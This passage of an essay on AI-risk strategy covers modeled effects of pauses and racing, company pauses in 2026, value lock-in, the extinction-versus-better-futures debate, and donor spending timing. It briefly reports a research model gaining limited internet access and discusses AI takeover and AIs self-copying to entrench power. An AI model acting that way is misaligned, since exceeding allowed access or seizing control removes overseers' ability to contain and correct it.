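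If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent, assuming that the first to finish ends the danger from both, for example by using its AI to defend against the other's. Under the same assumption, a 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers the chance to 29 percent, and a pause by both lowers it to 27 percent, so the leader would get almost the whole benefit without any agreement. The benefit nearly disappears if the follower's development continues to be dangerous until it finishes too. A joint pause of 24 months then leaves a risk of 79 percent, compared with 7 percent under the first assumption.

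The rival also changes which kind of slowdown is best. A monthly cap on risk lowers the danger from the leader's own systems from 75 to 65 percent, but raises the total danger from 80 to 97 percent if the rival keeps racing. Requiring the leader to use older models for research raises the total to 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end, when the rival can catch up and build equally dangerous systems.

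Free-riding is a milder problem for emissions cuts than for AI pauses, because a country that cuts emissions alone still reduces the world total unless its polluting industries move abroad. If a country pauses AI alone for too long, it may lose its lead, and with it much of its influence over how safely anyone develops the technology.

AI companies also compete for commercial leadership. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers three companies that each bear only a third of the extra hazard they create. If they decided together, they would accept another month's delay whenever it removed at least 0.0025 of cumulative hazard. A company racing the others would accept the delay only if it removed at least 0.083. Ignoring the harm to the other two companies, which is the counterpart of free-riding on emissions, raises the joint threshold by only 0.005, while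 competing for commercial leadership adds another 0.075.

Gan set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at the assumed speed, so this split partly reflects that choice. The contest's share of the extra risk from racing also falls with the full-speed risk, from about 65 percent when that risk is 75 percent to 44 percent when it is 25 percent. These shares are averages over both orders of removing the two causes.

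A company that slows down alone achieves some of what a common rule would. If all three companies slowed to the pace that is best for them as a group, the takeoff period would last 69 months and the risk would fall from 75 to 6 percent. If only one did, the others would slow down a little and the risk would fall to 57 percent, about a quarter of the possible reduction.

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, the risk would still be 54 percent even if the audits led every company to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, because the companies would respond by racing faster. If they also followed a common speed rule, the risk would be 4 percent.

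A joint pause between countries also becomes harder to sustain over time, because computing power keeps growing and a country that secretly resumes development can catch up faster. In Gan's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up if it resumed at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. The other country therefore has less time to notice and respond, and needs more expensive monitoring. With the assumed costs, both countries have reason to keep the agreement for only 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months. A limit on new chips could also make a pause last longer by slowing the growth in computing power.

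Agreement is harder between close rivals. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months. In that case, the agreement could never start at the assumed monitoring cost. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer spends part of its lead on extra precautions, because it needs no enforcement and ends by itself when others catch up. He adds that nobody knows who is ahead now, and that any lead is only a few months.

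### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have begun to pause, though for much less than a year. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says it now trains these models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI paused in response to a known fault, and for long enough to change how it contains its models.

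Anthropic slowed development without a particular incident prompting it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in September that slowing down could add a year or two for safety work. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also stopped general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research, compared with nine months in the AI Futures Project's example.

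In December, the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Gan's model helps explain why the effect is so small. In the model, even a company that stopped all capability research for six weeks at the start of the takeoff period would finish only about 15 days late, because its computing power would keep growing. Anthropic has stopped much less of its research than that, and its competitors haven't stopped.

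If each extra month lowers cumulative hazard by 0.117, an extra 2 or 3 days would lower a 75 percent risk by about a quarter of a percentage point. To lower it much more, Anthropic would have to use the six weeks for safety and security work that it would otherwise skip, or persuade its competitors to slow down too.

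## Which improvements to the long-term future can wait

A safety pause lowers the chance of catastrophe, but it does little to settle who will control powerful AI or what they will use it for if it turns out to be safe. Many people who expect such AI soon think those matters can wait. They reason that a catastrophe would end humanity's chance to improve anything, but if humanity survives, people can improve the world later, with more knowledge and far better tools. They therefore think people today should work on preventing catastrophe and leave other improvements for later.

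The earlier example of a dangerous decade shows why this is attractive. Cutting the risk from 20 to 18 percent was worth 2, and a reform that added 5 points to the value of the future if humanity survived was worth 4, so the reform looks like the better choice. But prevention is useless once the decade is over, whereas the reform may still be possible. Let w be the chance that it is, if humanity survives. A team that does prevention first and the reform afterwards can expect

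2 + 4.1w

The 4.1 is the reform's 5 points times the new 82 percent chance of survival. The total is more than 4 if w is above about 49 percent. If better tools would make the later reform three times as valuable, w only has to be above 16 percent. So it can be better to put prevention first even when the reform is worth twice as much, provided the reform can wait.

### What a catastrophe would end

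The danger of extinction is not in itself a reason to postpone reform, because extinction would waste a reform made today but would also prevent one planned for later. Preventing extinction comes first in the example because it has the earlier deadline.

Human extinction might also do less harm to the long-term future than the argument assumes. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill considers what would happen if humans died out but most other mammals survived. He thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe. The chance that nobody replaces humanity is then about a quarter. If the replacements would be as good as we are, preventing human extinction does about 75 percent less for the very long run than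 it first appears. These estimates are guesses, and they don't reduce the value of prevention to people alive today.

An AI that took control would probably build a civilisation of its own. People who think this would be bad for the long-term future have to believe that the AI would make worse use of that future than humans would. Trajectory improvement relies on the same kind of judgement about which distant futures are better. If the AI's civilisation were worth three quarters as much as a human one, prevention in the team's example would be worth 0.5 instead of 2, and the team should put prevention first only if w is above 85 percent.

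### How values could become permanent

Judging by history, w is usually high, because most institutions have lasted no more than a few centuries. MacAskill replies that rulers have lacked the means to make their choices last. They die, and they can't determine what their successors will value or create institutions that reliably carry out their wishes after they are gone. Advanced AI could remove all these limits.

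For example, a government that dominated the world could train an AI to understand a constitution and pursue the goal of enforcing it. The government would give the AI control of the police and the army, and store copies in many places so that no accident could destroy them all. As the working versions learned and changed, the government could reload the original to check that they still had the same goal. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Rulers might also live indefinitely, or design later generations to agree with them.

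MacAskill adopts a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which value lock-in is an event that greatly reduces the number of different values that could end up guiding powerful actors. Lock-in is therefore a matter of degree, and it doesn't require society to stop changing.

*Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, lists four occasions when this might happen. One is the handover of control to AI, with or without people's consent. If the systems that run the economy and the army keep the goals their developers gave them, those goals could shape everything that follows.

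A world government's constitution could also last for a very long time, especially with AI to enforce it, because the government would have no foreign rivals to defeat it.

The legal status of digital beings could also become hard to change. Nobody knows whether AI systems are or will be conscious. If some are, laws that treat them as property could permit mistreatment on an enormous scale, and their owners would have a financial reason to keep those laws. But giving AIs generous rights could also be a mistake. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that one vote per AI would give most political power to whichever AIs copied themselves fastest.

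The fourth is the division of resources in space. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country that captured much of it first could outgrow all the others without fighting them. Other stars may be easy to defend, because attackers would have to cross vast distances and the defenders could surround themselves with clouds of dust that destroy fast-moving ships. If so, whoever settles a star system first might keep it indefinitely.

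Events long before these occasions can influence them. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical dictator whose grip on power is secure for only ten years. The dictator uses that time to find ways of staying in power for another twenty years, during which general human-level AI arrives and makes the regime permanent.

Value lock-in can be harder to correct later than carbon lock-in. Coal plants wear out in a few decades even if nobody pays to close them early, but an AI that enforces a constitution can last indefinitely by replacing itself with exact copies. Any change would need the agreement of the people or systems in charge, who may benefit from refusing. In the earlier example of early and late action, carbon lock-in makes late action more expensive, while value lock-in can leave it with almost no chance of working.

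*MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an essay by the economist Robin Hanson, objects that no power on Earth would last forever, because it would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years. This objection matters little for decisions about timing, because at Stern's extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity has only a 0.005 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years. A lock-in of that length would cover nearly all of humanity's expected future.

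### Whether survivors would choose well anyway

Even if nothing becomes permanent early, people today do not need to work on reforms that survivors would make anyway. Bostrom makes a claim of this kind when he suggests that good enough civilisations tend to move towards the best course. *Beyond Existential Risk* takes this to mean that a civilisation able to achieve 1 percent of the possible value would go on to achieve something like 90 percent.

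Economics offers a reason to believe this. As people get richer, each extra luxury adds less to their lives, but their wish to do good may not weaken in the same way. People with almost unlimited wealth might therefore spend nearly all of it on doing good, even if they cared about it only slightly.

MacAskill and Assadi doubt that this would be enough. Rich people could devote their wealth to mistaken ideals, such as endless temples to a favoured god. They could also spend it competing to be the richest, which they can't all be, however much wealth there is. A dictator might learn what was right and not care, or avoid hearing the arguments for fear of being persuaded.

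The dispute affects whether to create the world government in the earlier example, which removes a 1 percent risk of extinction but makes the future 5 percent less valuable. A defender of Maxipok could justify creating it by arguing that such a future would recover the lost 5 percent, or that nearly all futures are either close to the best or close to worthless. MacAskill and Assadi call the second view "Dichotomy" and consider two further arguments for it.

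There may be a limit to how good a future can be. If a hundred billion people were free, safe and wonderfully happy, on an Earth whose nature had recovered, few of us would accept a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction for a 0.1 percent chance of something better still. If that world is already close to the limit, almost any decent future might be too. But suffering seems to have no such limit. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad, so making the worst futures less bad would remain very valuable.

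The other argument is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than ordinary uses, which would make almost every other future nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this. They again note that different groups may control different shares of the resources. If one group finds the best use and controls 30 percent of the resources, the future has about 30 percent of the possible value, and early work could raise that share.

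Prevention can be the better choice even if convergence is uncertain. If survivors would certainly make the team's reform themselves, winning it now is worth nothing. If there is a 60 percent chance that they would, winning it now is worth 40 percent of 4, or 1.6, which is less than the 2 from prevention. The two are worth the same when the chance is 50 percent.

### Whether the effects would last

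In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online discussion, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen said that extinction lasts forever, while changes to values and institutions seem far more likely to fade over time unless some lock-in event preserves them. He asked whether the case for trajectory work therefore depends on such events being likely soon.

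The value of a reform depends largely on whether its effects last. If only Stern's hazard of 0.1 percent a year remains after the dangerous decade, a reform with permanent effects is worth 4. If its effects fade by 1 percent a year, its value falls to 4 × 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 0.36. The gap grows as the hazard falls. At 0.01 percent a year, the fading reform is worth only about a hundredth as much as the permanent one. At Stern's hazard, a reform that will either last or fade by 1 percent a year is worth more than prevention only if the chance that it lasts is above about 45 percent.

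MacAskill replied that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely, though he had not thought about it much. Neither philosopher had data to settle the question. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill expects about a third of the variance in the value of the future to disappear this century, mostly because of events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. But a high chance of lock-in is not enough by itself, because the reform also has to be part of what becomes permanent.

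Some people think that only causing or preventing extinction makes a predictable difference to the distant future. If nobody can predictably affect what a civilisation is like that far ahead, that applies to an AI civilisation too. These people would therefore have a long-term reason to prevent the end of all civilisation but not to prevent an AI takeover. Yet very few people who prioritise AI risk hold that view.

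### What to leave to superintelligence

The strongest reason to wait is that AI may soon be much better than people at solving some of these problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the suggestion that people should work only on making superintelligence safe and then ask it to solve everything else, and they agree with it for some problems. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery enormously, someone who finds a new drug by hand today gets it to patients only a few years earlier. Rules for nanotechnology can probably wait too. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect nanotechnology to arrive late in an intelligence explosion, though they would like a few people to study it in the meantime.

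Other problems arise before AI is capable enough to help solve them. For example, someone could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or an AI company. A more capable system built later could not restore the balance of power, because whoever had seized control would control that system too.

A problem can also arrive late but be solvable only early. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an agreement between the United States and China that whichever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both might accept this before either has succeeded, because extra resources matter less the more a country already has, so a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's resources is better than a 20 percent chance of all of them. Once one country has succeeded, it no longer has that reason to share, and no amount of intelligence would give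 the other anything to bargain with.

Other opportunities close because precedents last and procedures are slow. The last major treaty on outer space has lasted nearly 60 years. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected important new agreements on space by about 2027. Political leaders and chief executives often stay in office for years, so the people who will decide how to use superintelligence may already be in office when it arrives.

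Early work can also make help from AI arrive sooner or be more useful. Many civil servants who handle sensitive information can't easily use the best AI models. Fixing the procurement and security rules that prevent this could give governments good advice months earlier, when a few months might matter a great deal. Developers can also decide whether an AI adviser will help a politician grab power, or flatter users instead of questioning them. A superintelligence can't make these choices for them before it has been designed.

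These conditions concern deadlines, so they don't show that every problem with an early deadline is worth working on. Signing a power-sharing agreement early is no use if neither country would keep it. But the conditions do make it hard to believe that w is high for all trajectory work. It is close to 1 for drug discovery and could be close to 0 for the agreement between rivals.

### Delaying a decision or improving it

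Trajectory work can either postpone a lock-in or try to make its content better. The table gives examples of both for the four occasions.

| Occasion | To delay it | To improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Handover to AI | Cap computing power | Spread control of AI among several institutions |
| World government | Give its charter an expiry date | Choose cautious, accountable people to design it |
| Status of digital beings | Require governments to renew early laws | Study which rights AI systems should have |
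| Division of space | Ban settlement for a time | Agree on principles for fair shares |

Delay requires less knowledge of what is right, which makes it attractive if people today are poor judges of distant values. Toby Tremlett, who organised the symposium, gives this as one of his reasons for favouring work against extinction in *Discussion Thread* (2025). Futures that would have seemed fine to him a century ago would probably seem bad to him now, so he is uncomfortable shaping the future beyond preventing extinction. He thinks most moral views recommend this and knows of no other proposal with such wide support.

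This worry is a good reason not to choose permanent values for our descendants, but a much weaker reason to do nothing about lock-in, since other people may be willing to choose for them. Someone who distrusts present judgement should want to stop the present generation, including its most confident members, from making its values permanent.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* makes a related objection about treaties. Nobody knows much about the world after an intelligence explosion, so a space treaty written now might be worse than one written later with a superintelligence's help. An expiry clause partly answers this objection. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes such clauses for all major new laws and institutions, and gives Intelsat as a precedent. Countries created this satellite network under interim agreements, whose temporary terms helped persuade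 countries other than the United States to join. They began to negotiate permanent agreements after five years, and these came into force four years later.

An expiry date may not end a treaty if the countries that gain most from it are strong enough to insist on renewing it. A 20-year term would also outlast an intelligence explosion that took only a few years, so Forethought suggests that some laws could instead expire after AI systems have done a certain amount of computation.

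Restrictions can also stay inactive until people need them. For example, a limit on claiming resources in space could take effect only when the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's. Companies would lose almost nothing today, so they might not oppose it. Such a clause takes so little effort that it is worth writing early, even if it will probably never matter. Inexpensive safety research can be worth doing for the same reason, even when most of it fails.

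Other delays could cause the harm they are meant to prevent. Hanson criticises MacAskill for wanting a central power strong enough to halt change for a while and limit competition between values. Slowing an intelligence explosion raises a similar problem. *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that a country with a large lead could slow down, but warns that a single leader might become powerful enough to rule everyone else. It therefore favours leadership by a group of democracies, a global project, or a country that divides control of AI among several companies.

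### The Existential Choices debate

Tremlett's symposium was part of a week-long debate in March 2025 on the EA Forum, a website for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. Participants debated whether an extra person or dollar would do more good by reducing the chance of "our" extinction or by improving the futures in which we survive.

People disagreed partly because "our" covered all intelligent life that began on Earth, including AI. If an AI killed every human and built its own civilisation, that might not count as extinction. A clarification of the terms on the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* page notes that most AI safety work therefore belonged on the side of improving futures, so a vote for better futures could be a vote for preventing an AI takeover.

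Estimates of the chance of extinction in this sense varied widely. Moorhouse put it at much less than 1 percent this century. MacAskill put the chance of passing a point after which extinction would be unavoidable at 1 to 5 percent. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global moratorium on advanced AI, put the chance of extinction without a moratorium at about 90 percent. He expected misaligned superintelligence to destroy all life on Earth and doubted that the AI itself would matter morally.

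Several people accepted that improving the future was important but doubted that anyone could do it. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris thought it was probably more important than preventing extinction but much less tractable. Zach Groff suspected the difference in tractability was smaller, and suggested work on digital minds and democratic institutions.

MacAskill argued that trajectory work is neglected enough to outweigh doubts about its tractability. If a life is valued at $10 million, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to remove a 0.1 percent chance that everyone in the country dies, so he expects money for prevention to appear as the danger becomes clearer. He doesn't expect a similar increase in interest in how people will use distant stars. Tremlett doubted that the $10 million figure, which was designed for much smaller decisions, could support this calculation.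 MacAskill also argued from experience that work on AI takeover had looked hopeless to him too a decade earlier, before researchers and new organisations found useful things to do.

The philanthropic adviser Tyler John was more suspicious of trajectory work and described it, with some exaggeration, as a long-term grab for power by people with particular values. Powerful people already compete hard for control of the present, so John concluded that trajectory work is most neglected where it changes who holds power only in the distant future.

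Some participants doubted that survival was good. John Salter expected the far future to contain more bad than good, in which case lowering the risk of extinction would make things worse and K₀ in the impact formula would be negative. Michael St Jules saw no benefit in creating extra people, however happy, but wanted to improve the lives of those who will exist. Both views favour trajectory work over preventing extinction, although prevention would still protect the billions of people alive now.

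Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has written about AI strategy, thought the question had limited practical use because much of the work people do affects both aims. Another contributor complained that few projects clearly serve one and not the other. Slowing an intelligence explosion does serve both, because it gives both safety researchers and governments more time. An expiry clause in a space treaty is an exception, because it would do almost nothing to prevent an AI catastrophe.

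## Dividing a budget between early prevention and later work

Donors and researchers have to allocate their budgets before anyone settles these arguments. Some work has an early deadline and some can wait, and unspent money may grow in the meantime. In 2026, people with much the same worries about AI disagreed about how much of its budget a large donor should spend before 2030. One estimate was about 5 percent, and another was 30 to 50 percent.

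### Why few people prepare for an early arrival

Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that preparing for human-level AI to arrive soon might deserve more work than preparing for it to arrive late, even though nearly everyone in 2015 thought a late arrival was more likely. If AI arrives soon, only the people already working on safety can help, whereas a late arrival would give decades of researchers time to make it safe.

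Work on a problem has diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt argues that when nobody knows whether a problem will take ten researcher-years or ten thousand, each doubling of effort adds roughly the same chance of solving it. The value of one more researcher-year is then proportional to 1/r, where r is the total number of researcher-years the problem will receive before people need the answer. An extra year is worth ten times as much on a problem that will get 100 researcher-years as on one that will get 1,000.

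Cotton-Barratt compared work for AI arriving within 20 years (S) with work for AI arriving in the five decades after that (L). The value of extra work on S, divided by the value of extra work on L, is

(p_S / p_L) × (n_S / n_L) × (r_L / r_S)

Here p is the chance of facing the problem, n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and r is the total work. The median guesses from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were that the early problem was 0.22 times as likely as the late one, that today's work would be 1.5 times as relevant to the early problem, and that the late problem would receive ten times as much work. The product is 3.3, so by these guesses extra work on the early problem was worth about three times as much as extra work on the late one, even though the early problem was much less likely.

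That calculation assumes that work done today doesn't attract more work later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite extreme, in which a field grows exponentially and anyone who makes it 1 percent larger today leaves it 1 percent larger for good. Then only the amount of past work matters. The median guess was that the late problem had already received three times as much work as the early one. That gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work on the late problem was worth about 1.5 times as much as work on the early one.

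The first formula gives 0.12 with all the lowest guesses and 153 with all the highest. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude and that the early case was possibly underfunded. There was also a social reason to expect underfunding. If AI has a 1 percent chance of coming soon, 99 times out of 100 the people who prepared for that will look as if they wasted their careers.

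### Planning for an unknown date

Forecasts of human-level AI have shortened so much that twenty years no longer counts as soon. Ord notes in *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) that in only five years, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for the time until human-level AI fell from about 50 years to about 5. He advises having broad timelines rather than short or long ones, because well-informed people still disagree and most of them are individually very unsure.

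Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, is known for expecting powerful AI soon. For each US presidential term, the table gives the probability he assigns, as Ord reports it, to the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Presidential term | Chance of arrival |
|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% |
| Next, to January 2033 | 35% |
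| The one after, to January 2037 | 13% |
| Later or never | 24% |

Kokotajlo's median year is 2030, but he gives a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 25 years. Ord's median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the pace of science and technology. His 80 percent range is 3 to 100 years.

Events since March suggest that the forecast dates for capabilities may be slightly too late. In August, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #181* that, by one measure, 19 of the 24 predictions *AI 2027* made for 2026 had already come true. But he added that the practical impact, which is what Ord's forecast is about, was smaller than he would have expected from such capable systems.

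Ord gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of coming within five years. The odds are then 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25, close to the 0.22 that researchers gave a 20-year window in 2015. Cotton-Barratt's argument therefore still applies, with five years in place of twenty. If the other 2015 guesses still held, which is a large assumption, extra work for the next five years would be worth nearly four times as much as extra work for later.

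Ord agrees that governments, universities and civil society should hedge more against advanced AI arriving early. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk are betting on an early arrival rather than hedging against it. A book takes about five years from plan to influence. On Ord's forecast, it has an 80 percent chance of being in time, so it keeps 80 percent of its expected value. The benefits of founding a field or an organisation can far outweigh a discount of that size. When someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results, Ord guesses that it remains the best about half the time after they allow for the chance that advanced AI arrives first.

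On Kokotajlo's forecast, the same book has less than an even chance of being in time. The two forecasts overlap a great deal, but they still imply quite different career advice.

The world will also change more if transformative AI takes longer to arrive. If it arrives in 2035, the leading companies and core technology will probably be different, and China may make much better chips. Plans that depend on today's officials or laboratories would lose much of their value, whereas a trained researcher can adapt.

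People can't store their labour for later, but they can spend their time recruiting and training others, which has a similar effect. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* explores this with a simple model. In the model, if the field has 1 percent of the labour it needs, can grow by 20 percent a year through recruitment, and expects AI around 2050, everyone should recruit until 2050 and only then begin research. This plan is an extreme version of the growth strategy that Ord recommended in 2014, and it fails completely if AI arrives in 2030.

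### How fast earlier models would spend

The same essay models how quickly donors should spend their money. In the model, donors decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research, and they invest the rest. If they have funded enough research when AI arrives, they spend what remains on other good causes, and if not, everyone dies. With AI expected around 2050, the best spending rate peaked at about 3 percent of capital a year. With a median of only ten years until AI arrives, it was still no more than 5 percent.

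Those low rates depend on money being useful after AI arrives. In an earlier draft of the model, leftover money was worth nothing, so donors spent a much larger share each decade, in some cases all of it.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a more detailed model in which leftover money has no value. A single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk and divides it between research and influence over AI developers. Research and influence add up to "preparedness". The chance that AI goes well follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly when preparedness is low, steeply in the middle, and slowly again near the top. The funder tries to maximize the chance of success, averaged over the dates when AGI might arrive.

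The best spending rate was generally between 5 and 35 percent of capital a year. Cook and Corlouer thought funders were spending 3 percent at most. If the median arrival date was 2030, the best rate was about 25 percent if safety was easy and 35 percent if it was hard. If the median was 2050, the best rate was about 15 percent if safety was easy and considerably less if it was hard.

Difficulty has opposite effects in these two cases because of the S-shaped curve. A funder facing a hard problem needs a lot of preparedness before extra money does much good. Spending quickly is the only chance of reaching that level if AI is coming soon, but a funder with decades left can let the money grow first.

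Cook and Corlouer also tested a "fire alarm", a clear sign that AI is about to arrive. Funders' results improved by 36 percent if they could spend 10 percent of their money in the six months after the alarm, and by 56 percent if they could spend 20 percent over a year. With Cook and Corlouer's inputs, being able to spend after the alarm slightly raised the best rate of spending before it, presumably because last-minute money achieves more when there is already research to build on.

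These numbers date from 2022. Cook and Corlouer chose the inputs by judgement, kept the returns to spending fixed over time, and admitted that they handled research by other people poorly. They also named the FTX Foundation as one of the main funders. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published. Their model did not include the risk that saved money might disappear before anyone spent it.

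### The case for saving until the intelligence explosion

MacAskill takes the opposite side in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a July 2026 conversation with his colleague Tom Davidson. He argues that donors who expect transformative AI should also expect very high returns from investing in it, plausibly 10 to 100 times their money, because markets don't seem to have priced it in. He would spend most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion rather than before it.

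Part of the argument is that money could buy more research later. Charities today grow slowly because good staff are hard to find. Once AI can fully replace human researchers, a donor could in effect hire thousands of researchers at once and direct them to neglected work. MacAskill and Davidson mention defences against pathogens, information security, understanding how AI systems work internally, and population ethics. Prices would shift quickly, and donors who adapted faster than large institutions could find unusually good bargains.

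So MacAskill's argument allows for spending after human-level AI arrives, unlike Cook and Corlouer's model, in which money left over at that point is worthless.

He also supports giving some money now. He estimates that today's good opportunities could absorb hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and he thinks the best use of money now is often to prepare for much larger and faster spending later. In a draft that Forethought shared with several people, he estimated that a large donor might want to give 5 percent of the current budget before the end of 2029.

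MacAskill and Davidson raise several problems themselves. New donors could crowd out the old ones. A large influx of money could attract grifters or distort a field. Donors' values might also change while they wait, though they could guard against this by irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation with a fixed constitution. MacAskill's main worry is that giving well on a large scale may depend on learning from one real project after another, a process that no amount of AI labour can speed up.

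### Manifund's reply

Manifund, which channels donations to charitable projects, had seen the draft and published *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* in August. It recommends that a large donor spend 30 to 50 percent of the budget before the end of 2029. Spread evenly from August 2026, that is about 9 to 15 percent of today's budget a year, which is within Cook and Corlouer's range. MacAskill's 5 percent, spread the same way, is about 1.5 percent a year.

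Manifund accepts that AI investments may do extremely well, but argues that other donors hold the same investments. Many owners of Anthropic and OpenAI shares have promised to give money away but can't yet sell. Once they can, the money of a donor who has waited will be a much smaller part of the total. In Manifund's example, a donor could give $1 billion this year and account for half of all funding. If the donor waits for the money to grow tenfold, the $100 billion a year that others are waiting to give will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion. The donor's $10 billion will then be about 1 percent of the total.

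The tenfold return cancels out in this example because everyone earns it. The saver is worse off because of the new money. Jeff Kaufman's *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) shows this without any investment returns. If other donors will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, a further $100,000 would be 9 percent of the charity's total this year but only 1 percent next year. On Cotton-Barratt's assumption about diminishing returns, the $100,000 would have to grow about ninefold in a year to make waiting worthwhile.

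The same assumption weakens MacAskill's argument about cheap AI labour. If each doubling of effort adds the same chance of success, a donor who pays for 1 percent of the work adds the same amount whether a dollar buys an hour of research or a month of it. Cheap labour lets every donor buy more research, so it doesn't make up for the saver's smaller share of the work. It helps the saver only if it allows progress on problems that money can't help solve today.

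How much new money will arrive is uncertain. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* (July 2026), Alexander Berger, who runs the funder Coefficient Giving, puts the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic donors at perhaps $400 billion. He thinks spending 10 percent a year, or $40 billion, is not a crazy assumption. The Stanford political theorist Rob Reich replies that in the two previous waves of concentrated wealth, the wealthy tended to give only 1 to 1.5 percent a year, despite very public efforts to encourage them to give more. At that rate, annual giving would be $4 to $6 billion, and most of it might go to causes other than AI.

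Suppose the new donors give $5 billion a year instead of $100 billion. In Manifund's example, others would then give $50 billion, and the patient donor's $10 billion would be 17 percent of the total. That is still well below half, so giving now remains better on this simple measure, but by a factor of three instead of fifty. A donor who thinks others will be slow to give therefore has a much better case for saving.

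Manifund also argues that new organisations need years to work out what to do and to earn trust, and that donors who give more now can study the results and improve. Denkenberger, a commenter on the EA Forum, gave growing crops in simulated nuclear-winter conditions as an example of work that money can't speed up much. MacAskill's category of spending that prepares for later giving covers some of this work. Manifund thinks the category covers most good giving today, because an ordinary grant to a new organisation also prepares it to grow.

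Manifund also doubts that donors will still have influence if they wait until AI systems can run a foundation. Handing those systems hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment could amount to letting AI take over. Manifund also thinks MacAskill underestimates how much a donor can usefully spend now, since the 2026 US elections alone will absorb about $20 billion. Some of its other examples, such as buying a college or giving $100 million to Manifund's own grants programme, show that donors can easily spend money quickly, but not that the money would do much good.

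### Prevention or a better future

Mowshowitz calls MacAskill's position "bonkers". He argues that anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend as quickly as possible on making it go well. By the time donors can use their savings, people may be dead or have lost control. If things are instead going well, funding will be abundant and the best chances to affect the outcome will have passed. He accepts that donors may hedge across different possible futures and save for themselves. But he objects to buying AI shares in order to give more later, partly because this could bring the danger sooner.

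These outcomes leave out the period MacAskill has in mind, when AI is doing most of the research but nobody has yet won or lost. Whether saved money is any use depends on how long that period lasts. In Gan's scenario it lasts 18 months, and half of the progress comes in the last three months. A foundation that needs a year to choose its grants would miss most of the period, while one that had chosen projects and agreed contracts in advance might not.

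Carol N (2026), who posted Manifund's reply on the EA Forum, thinks the two sides differ over what the money is for. MacAskill believes that futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in value, so steering towards the best ones matters more than preventing extinction. Someone who holds that view worries relatively less about dying first, and may see more clearly how to influence the long-term future once the intelligence explosion has begun. Mowshowitz cares most about surviving that explosion.

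This explains a good deal of the disagreement, but MacAskill's view of the future doesn't by itself determine when to spend. He himself identifies events that could lock in values early, and rival countries can agree to share power only before one of them has won. A donor who cares most about trajectory improvement may therefore still need to spend early.

### A budget divided in two

A small model shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose all the funders together have a budget of 1. They spend x on prevention now and save y = 1 − x for trajectory improvement, and each saved dollar eventually does as much as R dollars would today. The risk of catastrophe is

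0.2 × e^(−x)

It is 20 percent if they spend nothing now and 7.4 percent if they spend everything. If humanity survives, the future is worth

0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − e^(−0.5Ry))

where 1 is the best possible future and a catastrophe is worth 0. Without any later work, the future is worth 0.5. If the funders save everything, it is worth 0.58 when R is 1 and 0.66 when R is 3, and no amount of money can raise it above 0.7. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

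The expected value is the chance of survival times the value of the future. Funders should move money into early prevention until the last dollar does equal good in either use:

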